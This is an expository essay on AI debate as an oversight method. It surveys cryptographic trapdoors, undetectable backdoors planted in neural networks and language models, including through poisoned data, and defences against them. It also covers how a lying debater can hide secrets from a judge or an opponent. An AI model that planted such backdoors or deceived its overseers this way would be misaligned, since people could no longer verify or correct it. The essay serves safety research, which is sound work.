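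The researchers started with a formula and two secret 51-digit numbers, u and v, and calculated

p = 1155u⁶ + 1090u⁵v + 440u⁴v² + 531u³v³ − 348u²v⁴ − 223uv⁵ − 1385v⁶.

They tried different values until p was a 1,024-bit prime with the other properties that standards recommend. This took 12 hours of processor time. The resulting p has 309 digits and looks random. Anyone who knows the formula and the values of u and v can find discrete logarithms much faster with the special number field sieve.

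Even with the trapdoor, the preparation took two months and used about 385 years of processor time. After that, recovering an individual secret took 80 minutes. At the time, attacking an ordinary prime of this size was estimated to require special hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

If somebody leaked the formula along with u and v, an outsider could confirm the trapdoor by calculating p. Without them, an outsider would have to search more than 2^80 possible formulas, which would take at least as much computation as attacking the system directly. Fried and colleagues looked for a quicker test and found none, so the claim that nobody can detect the trapdoor is a hardness claim that rests on failed attempts. They also found no trapdoored prime in wide use, but add that one would expect this if such trapdoors are hard to detect. An opponent therefore cannot refute a debater who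 says "this published prime has no trapdoor", whether or not the debater is lying.

At a 1992 conference, most members of an expert panel agreed that an undetectable trapdoor of this sort appeared difficult to construct. They were discussing 512-bit primes, for which the methods of the time left too few usable formulas to hide a trapdoor among. Longer primes and better algorithms later removed that obstacle.

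### Dual EC

Dual EC was a random number generator adopted by NIST and the American standards body ANSI. It used two fixed points on a curve. Someone who chose the points so that one was a known multiple of the other could predict the generator's future output from a sample of its earlier output. The standard included default points but no explanation of where they came from.

Outsiders could show that a trapdoor was possible, but finding the multiple from the points alone is another discrete logarithm problem. Stronger evidence came in 2013, when newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that referred specifically to a backdoor in Dual EC. NIST withdrew its recommendation. According to Fried and colleagues, NIST mentioned the unexplained origin of the points and public doubts about whether to trust them, but did not claim that anyone had found the trapdoor.

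Generating new points didn't remove the danger. Juniper Networks used its own points in its network equipment. In December 2015 it announced that an attacker had changed the source code. The changes replaced one of the points. Nobody could tell from the new point alone whether it had a trapdoor, but the unauthorised change was evidence that it did. For Alice's N, the equivalent evidence would be a record of how she produced it, if the judge could obtain one.

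### Numbers that leave no room for a secret

Fried and colleagues conclude that users can protect themselves against hidden trapdoors in primes only by requiring "verifiably random" primes. The designer picks a short number, called a seed, runs it through a public hash function, and generates the prime from the result. Anyone who has the seed can repeat the calculation. This blocks the trapdoor because its builder has to start with the formula and use whatever prime it produces, not one generated from a seed.

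Trying one seed after another wouldn't help the builder either. Formulas and secret numbers of the size Fried and colleagues used can produce at most about 2^420 primes, out of more than 2^1010 primes with 1,024 bits. But this defence works only if weak primes are rare. If a liar knew of a secret weakness that affected one prime in a million, it could try about a million seeds and publish one that gave a weak prime. Fried and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a seed doesn't show that the seed was chosen honestly.

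Some designers use the digits of π or e, which nobody could have chosen for a hidden purpose. Internet standards include primes derived from both. But the designer still chooses which constant to use, where to start and how to turn the digits into a prime. Twenty independent choices between two options would give a liar about a million candidate primes.

A judge who treated every missing seed as a sign of dishonesty would misjudge many honest people. The US standard for one family of primes makes publishing the seed optional, and OpenSSL, a popular software package, didn't display it by default. In September 2016, internet scans found more than 900,000 web servers using a set of parameters whose specification gave no seeds.

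The debaters can instead choose a number together. Alice picks a random string and sends Bob a commitment to it, which hides the string but prevents her from changing it later. Bob announces his own string, Alice reveals hers, and they combine the two digit by digit. If either string is random and independent of the other, the result is random too. A debater who refuses to finish has to lose, because otherwise Alice could abandon any result she disliked.

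This procedure assumes that Alice can't change what is in the envelope. One of the eight schemes Naskrecki examined was a commitment that could be opened to any message. The procedure also assumes that at least one debater tries to make the result random. Two copies of the same network might, without communicating, choose strings that combine into a number with a trapdoor. Having the judge supply the random digits avoids both problems, but only when the debate can use a new number. If the debate is about a program that already contains N, generating a new number doesn't help the judge find out whether N has a trapdoor.

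When the numbers already exist, the judge can refuse to rely on any that a debater can't explain. Alice would then have to show the factors of N, or the number r, before the judge accepted that nothing unlocks her program. This rule works only if the judge can spot the numbers that matter and check the explanations. It also rules out honest arguments that depend on an old standard whose seed has been lost. A judge can't apply it to a trained neural network, because nobody can explain the network's billions of numbers one by one.

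### Giving the opponent a fresh problem

An honest debater can also use trapdoors. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a test with planted problems for when Bob can't find the false step in Alice's argument. Bob can give a fresh copy of Alice a problem whose solution he knows. If the copy can't answer it, Bob may continue the debate on that problem, where his secret gives him the advantage. If the copy answers it, he has to challenge a step in Alice's original argument.

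Suppose Alice says she can tell whether any large number has a factor ending in 7. Bob multiplies twenty pairs of primes and asks a copy of Alice about each product. If he chooses the pairs so that yes and no are equally likely, a copy that guesses will get all twenty right only about once in a million attempts.

The approach works only if Bob can create problems with secrets and the copy can't distinguish these problems from the ones that arise in the debate. If Bob chooses his primes even slightly differently, the copy may notice and truthfully say that it can't answer.

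The reader who objected that the copy could always say "I don't know" also pointed out that a fresh copy would notice it lacked the secret factors. This is a serious problem when Alice built N, because she knows its factors, and a copy's failure to factor another number doesn't contradict anything she said about N. The reply included no fix for this protocol, but mentioned a different one with better properties.

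Bob's challenge tests a general ability, so it works best when Alice also bears the burden of proof. If Alice says she can work out the answer from N alone, Bob can test her on fresh numbers. If she says she knows the answer because she built N, the judge can ask for the factors. If she gives neither explanation, the judge has no reason to accept her claim.

Brown-Cohen and Irving report that planting works for factoring, because multiplication produces the problem and its solution together. It also works for some logical formulas, where Bob can pick a solution first and write conditions that it satisfies. It fails for the cryptographic puzzle described earlier, because Bob can't choose the output.

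They also considered restricting debates to kinds of problems where a question and its opposite come up about equally often. Bob could then take any question and any proposed solution, check whether the solution works, and pose the opposite question if it doesn't. But the opposite of an easy question can be very hard. A computer can quickly determine whether two points in a network are connected by a route of at most a given length. The opposite question, whether they are connected by a route longer than that length that visits no point twice, is NP-hard. The restriction would therefore require debaters to solve problems beyond their ability.

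It remains unclear which problems the challenge can handle. Someone replying to the post suggested that factoring may be unusual. For most tasks of the form "find me the best X", extra work gradually produces better answers, so Bob can often win by working a little longer than Alice. Factoring has almost no intermediate results between knowing no factor and having one. The person replying said that somebody would have to show that such wide gaps occur only in problems with extra structure that the honest debater can exploit.

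## Backdoors in neural networks that provably cannot be detected

The trainer of a large neural network can hide a backdoor among its billions of numbers. A backdoor is behaviour that the trainer can switch on with an input called a trigger. If a debater falsely claims that a model has no backdoor, an opponent could refute the claim by producing a trigger, but may have no feasible way to find one.

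Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, illustrate the danger with a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it find, for any application, a tiny change that makes the model approve the loan, such as different final digits in the amount requested. It can sell this service to applicants. Random tests won't expose the backdoor, because almost no genuine application triggers it.

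### What the tester can see

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor by comparing two procedures for producing a model. The honest procedure, Train, returns a clean model. The dishonest procedure, Backdoor, returns a model and a key that lets anyone who has it turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can identify which procedure produced a model more than negligibly better than guessing.

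A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can detect it only by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the tester also sees the complete model, including its weights (the numbers that determine what it does).

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that produces whatever output a user wants if the user hides a password in the least important digits of an input. A tester who can only submit inputs has essentially no chance of guessing a 128-bit password, but a tester who can read the model will find the password written there.

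White-box undetectability makes all refutations hard to find, not only triggers. Suppose Bob had limited computing power but could often study a backdoored model and find evidence that the judge's procedure H accepts. Anyone could then test a model by letting Bob study it and giving his evidence to H. The test would flag backdoored models as often as Bob succeeds, and it would never flag a clean model, because H never accepts evidence against a true claim. If no efficient test works, Bob must almost always fail.

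This argument assumes that Bob's only evidence is the model itself. He could refute the claim if he had a leaked key or a record of how the company trained the model.

### A backdoor that checks signatures

A digital signature lets one person sign messages with a secret key and anyone else check them with a public key. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge a signature. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor controls the output, and otherwise the model behaves as before.

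They prove that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor of this kind. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, even by reading the weights. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning someone who has seen many triggers still can't make a new one.

But a tester who can read the weights may not need a trigger, because the construction does nothing to hide the signature check. An honest debater who finds such a check in a loan model can show it to the judge without producing a trigger, much as the remainder calculation shows that a number has factors without naming them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think some versions might be harder to spot, but they don't prove it.

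### A secret in the random numbers

The same researchers also prove a white-box result for models that use random Fourier features. Such a model has one hidden layer. Each unit multiplies the input numbers by random numbers, adds the products and a random shift, and takes the cosine of the sum. Training adjusts only the weight on each cosine and keeps the random numbers fixed. The model outputs yes or no depending on whether the weighted sum of the cosines is positive.

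A dishonest company can follow this method exactly, on the bank's own data, except that it draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the sign of the total and flips the answer.

Even a tester with the weights and the training data can't feasibly tell these numbers from honestly generated ones if a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. The problem is to tell random data from data with a faint repeating pattern in one secret direction. It is at least as hard as finding fairly short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers often rely on lattice problems, but nobody has proved that these problems are hard. A similar theorem covers another type of network with one hidden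 layer and depends on a different unproved assumption.

These theorems cover only a small family of models. Networks in practice usually have many layers, and training adjusts the initial random numbers, which might destroy the pattern. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also copy the key for random Fourier features by subtracting one from the other.

Many ordinary models have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the random-features construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. So Bob can't refute "this model has no backdoor" just by showing the judge a slightly altered application that changes the model's answer, because a clean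 model might have one too.

### Deeper networks and language models

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the white-box result to any training method, provided the trainer then obfuscates the model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. If one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, the backdoor can be white-box undetectable and non-replicable. A version for language models also uses steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

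Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe theirs as far from practical. The guarantee also applies only when the backdoored model is compared with an honest model that its trainer has obfuscated too. A judge could avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models, though companies may want to obfuscate their models to protect trade secrets.

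Other results cover models closer to those in use, but with weaker guarantees. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work on language models with triggers that nobody can feasibly find, even with the weights. These backdoors aren't fully white-box undetectable, so a tester might still notice that a model has one. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove a white-box result for ordinary image classifiers, but they compare the backdoored model with a clean model made by adding random noise to the original's weights. Anyone who has the original weights can see that they were changed.

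Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for deep networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers and compresses the input. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The trainer keeps a secret list of numbers, z. Adding z to any input barely changes the model's output. A judge can check z by running the model on z and on an input of all zeros, then comparing the outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without z can feasibly find any two inputs that differ this much but give outputs this close.

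Even unlimited computing power barely helps a tester here. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the best possible test has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. When n is 10,000 times m, this limit is about 1%, so a Bob with unlimited computing power who never accuses an honest trainer could refute only about 1% of false claims.

Bob could still find z by trying every possibility. But clean models of this type contain such lists too, so finding one doesn't show that anyone planted it. A backdoored model differs from a clean one almost entirely in what its trainer knows. The claim "This model has no backdoor" is therefore much like "I do not know the secret key", and Bob can't determine from the weights whether it is true.

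### Backdoors from poisoned training data

All these constructions require control over the weights or the random numbers. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has a harder task. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who use a secret rule to decide which inputs are triggers, and then train a model to respond to them.

If this works, the training process has learned the rule from the labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process and get a model that recognises triggers just as well. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key affects the model only through the labels.

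Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed reply to triggers, and the defender trained a fresh copy to say whether an input was a trigger. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight and added the results, and the list was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Other experiments used three published attacks on text.

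| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sum with 16 secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models fitted 82% to 87% of their training examples under the hard rule, but did no better on new ones than guessing, which would give 50%. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule isn't cryptographically secure, but it defeats the standard training method that both sides used.

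The difficulty for a debate is that the defender starts with labelled triggers, any of which might already refute "this model has no backdoor". Kaneko notes that the theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour.

Another experiment comes closer to what Bob needs. The trigger was a set of secret strings that all had to appear in the input, and the defender used an existing search method to get likely triggers from the backdoored model. With up to eight strings, the defender could reconstruct the rule, using at most about three times as many examples as when it had perfect labels. With ten, it usually failed even with 10,000 examples. But the defender knew exactly what reply the backdoor would produce, whereas an honest debater may not know what bad behaviour to look for.

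A poisoned model's training data would also help Bob, because it contains the poisoned examples. But he would have to be sure that the trainer had handed over the real data, and then recognise those examples among the others.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

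The idea comes from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n), but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, you can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time. If you repeat this with new values of u, the most common result will almost certainly be correct.

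Suppose the correct output of a model is 2x + 1, but an attacker has made it answer 50 when x is 4. The repair runs the model on two random inputs instead of on 4. If these are 1 and 3, the outputs are 3 and 7, and the straight line through (1, 3) and (3, 7) gives the correct answer, 9, at x = 4. Repeating this with many random pairs and taking the median removes the effect of an occasional bad answer.

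Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a version of this works when each input is a list of many numbers. They run the model the same number of times however long the list is, though small errors in the model's outputs can grow in proportion to the list's length.

Removing a backdoor can work even when detecting it fails, because the attacker controls the model but not the correct answers. Detection requires some visible difference between backdoored and clean models, and the attacker has made sure there isn't one. The repair instead relies on knowing that the correct answers lie close to a straight line. It produces nearly the same result from any accurate model the attacker might choose.

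The defender can check the model's average accuracy on random examples, but usually has to assume that the correct answers have a form the proofs cover: close to linear functions, polynomials, or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call these results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work for real models.

Some other ways of cleaning a model are less reliable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse smoothing, which averages the model's answers over inputs close to the one of interest. It removes backdoors that need only a small change to the input, but an attacker who knows how far the averaging reaches can use a larger change. They also prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves it unchanged, which means more training can't be relied on to remove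 a backdoor.

### Watching for the trigger

A defender can check each input as it arrives instead of inspecting or repairing the model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game.

1. The attacker chooses a clean model and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the clean model almost everywhere else.
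4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger is chosen at random because an attacker who could choose it could hide a backdoor too easily. With a random trigger, the defender can win efficiently whenever the models belong to a class that is efficiently learnable from examples. The defender learns how the model normally behaves and checks whether the model's answer on the suspicious input fits.

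A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, so the defender can look for triggers by counting the questions. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible end points. Fewer than one random input in a million reaches an end point 30 or more questions deep. If the backdoored tree disagrees with the clean one on at most one input in 2^60, the trigger's depths in the two trees must add up to at least 60. Its depth in the clean tree is almost certainly below 30, so its depth in the backdoored tree must be above 30. The defender can flag any input that goes that deep.

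This defence also has limits. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can win against attackers who can use any program of reasonable size. Even a defender who is given the trigger can't tell that it is one.

### When a debater denies that there is a backdoor

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a model has no backdoor. Showing the backdoor's trigger would refute her, but Bob can't do that if only she has it and he has no feasible way to find it.

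The theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist in some kinds of model, but the judge can't learn from them how often anyone plants one. A judge who assumes every model has one will be unfair to honest trainers.

A trigger refutes Alice only if nobody could easily have found a similar input for a clean model. The list z meets this condition if the cryptographic assumptions hold. For a signature backdoor, the judge could pick twenty applications and watch someone with the key flip the model's answer on every one by slightly changing the application. That would be strong evidence against a model that is supposed to resist such changes.

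Alice also has to keep the trigger secret, which gets harder once she uses it. A bank that stores its loan applications will store the triggers too, and Bob could look for them among loans that the bank should obviously have refused. Her claim is therefore hardest to refute before anyone has used the backdoor.

Bob's failure to find the trigger depends on an unproved hardness assumption, and on Alice keeping her key and her records from him.

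If both debaters are copies of one network and the debate is about that network, whoever planted the backdoor is probably a person or company that controlled the training. The copies needn't have the secret key. A network with a signature backdoor needs only the public key to recognise a trigger, and it can't produce a trigger from that key alone. Alice and Bob are then equally ignorant, as they are about the factors of RSA-2048, so the judge learns little from Alice's denial.

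A debater could have planted the backdoor itself if it had trained the model under discussion, for example by choosing the random numbers for a new model. Even an identical copy of Alice wouldn't know a key she had generated at random during this work, unless it could read her records. Christiano and colleagues point out that training could also produce harmful hidden behaviour that nobody planted. In that case, a defender could study the whole training process for clues.

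### Claims about how someone trained or cleaned the model

The judge can instead ask Alice to defend a claim about the model's history, such as "I trained this model with this code, this data and these random numbers". Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that existing methods could let a trainer prove this without making the judge repeat the training. The judge would also have to supply the random numbers or make sure they were generated honestly, because tampering with them is enough to plant the backdoor for random Fourier features. The same precaution would block the backdoor based on z.

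An honest Alice can meet this standard if she knows about it before training begins. Meeting it takes considerably more computation than training alone, and the standard doesn't rule out poisoned data. It also works poorly when the bank hires a company for its expertise, since the company then chooses the training method.

Alice could also say "I cleaned this model with procedure R". If she is lying about running R correctly, Bob can rerun it and point to a step she got wrong, without finding a trigger. For the repair based on straight lines, he can also refute her claim that the model is safe to use by showing that it is inaccurate on average, or that the correct answers aren't close to a straight line. If R's conditions hold, the judge can rely on the repaired outputs within the proven error, whether or not there was a backdoor.

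The value of this claim depends on how well R works. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened their backdoor in some tests but not consistently, so a truthful "I retrained this model" would offer little reassurance. The stronger guarantees for removing backdoors don't yet extend to language models, so the judge could confirm that Alice had run R on one and still not know whether it had worked.

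## The assumption that both debaters know the same things

Giving both debaters the same weights, as Irving and colleagues proposed, doesn't ensure that they know the same things. For example, if Alice generates a key at random, an identical copy of her doesn't know it. What a debater can tell the judge also depends on its context (the prompt, documents and messages it has read), the tools it can use, how much computing it can do before answering, and the random numbers it draws while generating text.

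For the purposes of debate, two debaters know the same things if each could show the judge any refutation that the other could. Strictly, debate only requires the honest debater to know at least as much as the liar. But the people who set up a debate can't tell in advance which debater will be honest, so they have to aim for equal knowledge.

In each row of this table, one thing differs between the debaters and the other four are the same.

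| What differs | What Alice can know and Bob can't |
|---|---|
| Weights | Alice's training data included a medical journal that reported a drug's side effects |
| Context | Alice's prompt includes an email in which a builder admits that a beam is cracked |
| Tools | Alice can search a company's database to see whether a customer paid |
| Computing power | Alice can test a billion inputs to a program, while Bob can test only a thousand |
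| Private randomness | Alice picks two large primes at random and publishes only their product |

Even when nobody creates a secret, one debater can learn something by chance that the other doesn't. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, spend the same time testing a program on inputs they choose at random, and each independently has a 10% chance of finding its only bug. If Alice finds the bug and says there isn't one, there is a 90% chance that Bob has no bug to show the judge.

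In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one debater can know something the other doesn't. One model plays both debaters, with different prompts, and each reasons in private before writing a visible message. If Alice notices a mistake in her solution while reasoning, Bob has to find it himself.

### A coin that nobody reveals

Irving and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hidden coin. Suppose Alice has seen how the coin landed, Bob and the judge haven't, and the rules assign Alice to argue for tails. She can make the same speech whether the coin landed heads or tails. Bob hasn't seen the coin, so his reply can't depend on it. Nothing the judge hears then depends on how the coin landed, so the judge will be right half the time however long the debate lasts.

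The outcome is different if both debaters have seen the evidence and can reveal it. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a game in which two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. The players can say anything about the photograph, and each can reveal one pixel. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal the pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge can take her statement as true. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, provided the players knew how to play.

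Bob's silence is informative only because he has seen the photograph. If he hadn't, he wouldn't know which of Alice's statements to use his pixel on. The game also depends on the pixels being genuine. Irving and colleagues stress that debate works only if the material debaters reveal can't itself be a lie, so it wouldn't help if Alice could show the judge a different coin.

### Knowing that a claim is false and showing it

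Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Bob would see the activations from Alice's earlier turns. Training would treat these numbers as fixed, so that Alice doesn't learn to adjust them to manipulate him. They say this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute".

Bob discovers a lie when he learns that Alice's claim is false. He refutes it when he gives the judge evidence that the judge's procedure H accepts. Whether he can refute a lie he has discovered depends on what Alice is hiding.

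If Alice is hiding the factors of a number she built, and Bob can read them in her activations, he can show them to the judge. But if she saw a coin land heads and says it landed tails, Bob can tell the judge only that her activations represent heads. She can deny it, and a judge who can't interpret activations can't tell who is right.

Shared activations would therefore be most useful when the secret is something the judge can check, such as a factor, a password or the input that crashes a program. They would also remove Alice's advantage from finding a bug by luck, because Bob could read what she had found. They wouldn't reveal a bug that neither debater had found. Irving and colleagues describe sharing activations as a possible refinement but report no experiment with it. How easily one network could detect another's lies from its activations still has to be tested.

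### Questioning a separate copy

Cross-examination is meant to get information from Alice without reading her activations. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI developed it in 2019 while running debates between people about physics puzzles. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

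Early debates were unreliable even when motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters often avoided committing to anything. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if an iceberg's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question.

The team's rules let a debater choose any earlier statement by the opponent and question a copy of the opponent from the moment it made that statement. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The questioner can repeat the question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer helps most. Experimenters can do this with an AI system by saving its state and restarting it. They can't copy a person, so the team devised substitutes for human debaters, such as playing in teams of two.

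Suppose the liar says the water level falls because the ice cube is "less dense than ordinary ice". This is false of the frozen water alone, and though it is true of the ice and bubble together, it is irrelevant, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and melting barely changes that weight. In an ordinary debate, the liar can switch between the two meanings. A copy of the liar doesn't know which meaning will be convenient later, so it has to choose one, and the honest debater can quote its answer.

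The liar can avoid contradictions by settling every detail in advance, but then the honest debater can search a fixed story for flaws. If the liar improvises instead, a copy of it may give different answers. When a story has ten details, each with two equally likely versions, a copy that improvises independently has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the liar on all ten. Copies of the same network might match more often, because they may tend to invent the same details.

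A lie about the coin has almost no details, so the copy only has to say "tails", as Alice did. Repeating the question helps if the copy sometimes slips. If it admits the truth 5% of the time, asking ten times gives about a 40% chance of at least one admission. But if an honest debater misspeaks in 1% of its answers, asking ten times gives about a 10% chance of at least one damaging answer, so the judge can't treat every slip as proof of a lie.

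The copy can also refuse to answer or say that it doesn't know. If every copy does this, Bob has no contradiction to quote. An honest debater who doesn't know would also answer this way. The judge then needs a separate rule about silence, such as those courts use to force disclosure.

Cross-examination also can't extract a fact that the copy never had. If Alice searched a database after her opening statement, a copy from before the search doesn't have the result. Bob would have to question a later copy, and he might not know about the search.

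### Mathematical models of what the debaters know

In the model in Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), both debaters have equal knowledge because the first step picks a world at random and shows it to both of them. The paper analyses a simple version of this model called feature debate.

1. The world is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features, and the question asks for the value of some function f of these features.
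2. Alice answers a and Bob answers b.
3. They take turns revealing features, N each. Lying about a feature would be pointless because the judge could check it.
4. The judge starts with the correct probability of every possible world, updates on the revealed features, and arrives at an estimate e.
5. Alice scores |e − b| − |e − a|, and Bob scores the negative of this. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins.

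Kovařík and Carey prove that optimal play leads to the true answer whenever f depends on at most N features. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features without the other's help, so neither can gain by giving a false answer.

This argument fails if only one debater can see the relevant feature. Suppose that feature is a coin flip, equal to 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and each debater can reveal one feature. The coin has landed heads, the judge's starting estimate is 1/2, and the rules assign Alice the answer 0 and Bob the answer 1. If Bob can see the coin, he reveals it, the judge's estimate becomes 1, and Alice scores −1. If only Alice can see it, she reveals something irrelevant, the estimate stays at 1/2, and the debate is a tie.

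If the rules let Alice choose her answer, she does better by telling the truth. If Bob doesn't know how the coin landed and answers 1/2, Alice can answer 1, reveal the coin and score 1/2. So a debater that is only trying to win has a reason to share private information it can prove. The danger is a debater committed to a false answer, either because the rules assigned that answer or because the debater has an aim outside the debate.

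Kovařík and Carey leave the case where debaters have imperfect information to an extension of their model. They say this case matters for questions about human preferences, such as which restaurant someone should visit, because the debaters may not know what the person likes.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) compares debaters who know what evidence the other has with debaters who don't. In its main example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage have more often gone with higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 supporting examples and the other has 8. Each submits four, and the politician checks them. Since both can find four, the politician needs a rule that favours whoever had more to choose from. The first economist has 35,960 possible sets of four, and the second has 70.

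If each economist knows which examples the other has, the politician can use a rule that picks the wrong economist at most 0.0035% of the time. If they don't, the politician can rank every possible submission at random in advance and choose whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The economist with the weaker case then wins with probability 70/(35,960 + 70), or about 0.19%. That is more than 50 times the 0.0035% figure, but both are upper limits, and a better rule might make fewer errors.

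Some of this gap is unavoidable in general. Suppose the side that should win has at least m possible arguments and the other side has at most n. If the debaters know each other's options, the judge's error can fall faster than any fixed power of n/m as the ratio shrinks. If they don't, Heckett and Conitzer show that in some cases no rule has an error below n/(2m).

Having more evidence can make the right side lose more often. Suppose the debater who should lose holds one move from rock, paper, scissors, chosen at random, and the debater who should win holds only the move that beats it. The usual rules of the game then pick the right winner every time. But if the debater who should win holds all three moves and doesn't know which one the opponent holds, that debater has to guess, and no rule for picking the winner brings the error below 1/6.

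In these examples, the right side has better arguments to choose from. If neither debater has anything to show, random ranking picks the wrong side half the time, as in the debate about the coin.

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, asks how much debate gains when two models know different things. In this model, answers are points in a space with many dimensions, and each debater can give only answers that lie in its own part of the space, much as a flat sheet is part of a room. The judge scores an answer by how far it points in a preferred direction. Alice's best score on her own is K, and η measures how much of the preferred direction lies in Bob's part of the space but outside Alice's. If K is at least as high as Bob's best score, debate improves on it by

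Δ = √(K² + η²) − K.

When K is 0.8, debate adds only about 0.006 if η is 0.1, but 0.2 if η is 0.6. If both debaters know exactly the same things, η is zero and debate adds nothing. Young concludes that running both debaters on the same weights removes the advantage of debate.

This conclusion depends on a judge who always scores answers correctly. A real judge can miss a mistake, and an opponent who knows no more than Alice can still point it out. In the training experiments where one model played both sides, the debaters argued about mathematics questions before another AI model acting as judge. The team's post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that adding an opponent made the judge less likely to reward wrong answers, so an opponent with equal knowledge can evidently still help.

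Young's formula also doesn't capture the problem of the coin. If Alice knows everything Bob knows and more, Bob adds nothing, so Δ is zero. In that case, the formula assumes that Alice can and will give the best answer alone. Young does discuss knowledge that only one debater has, but in the worked example each debater knows something the other doesn't. Alice reveals what she knows because Bob would otherwise win with what he knows, but Bob can't put that pressure on her if he knows nothing about the coin.

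Young separately considers debaters who withhold information. If a debater reveals only information irrelevant to the judge's preferences, the other debater learns nothing useful, however many rounds they play. A small game shows how competition can lead debaters to withhold information. In the game, an answer scores 10 if both debaters share what they know, 6 if neither does, and 2 if only one does. Each debater receives this score, and any debater that holds back also gets a bonus, which represents the advantage of arguing only for its own side.

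Alice chooses first. With a bonus of 3, she shares, because 10 is better than 6 + 3, and Bob then shares too. With a bonus of 5, she holds back, because 6 + 5 is better than 10. Bob then holds back as well, although he would have shared if she had. The temptation to withhold may be stronger in a zero-sum debate, where the debaters don't both benefit from a better answer as they do in this game.

### Experiments on who knows what

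Most debate experiments give both debaters the same information and give the judge less. Irving and colleagues recommended this design in 2018 because they wanted to study the supervision of systems more capable than people before such systems existed. They replaced a debater who "thinks better" than the judge with one who "knows more".

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), both debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, but the paper warns that access to a text is a limited kind of expertise. Two debaters can also both read a decisive sentence and never mention it, and the paper says its experiment didn't show that debate extracts everything the debaters know.

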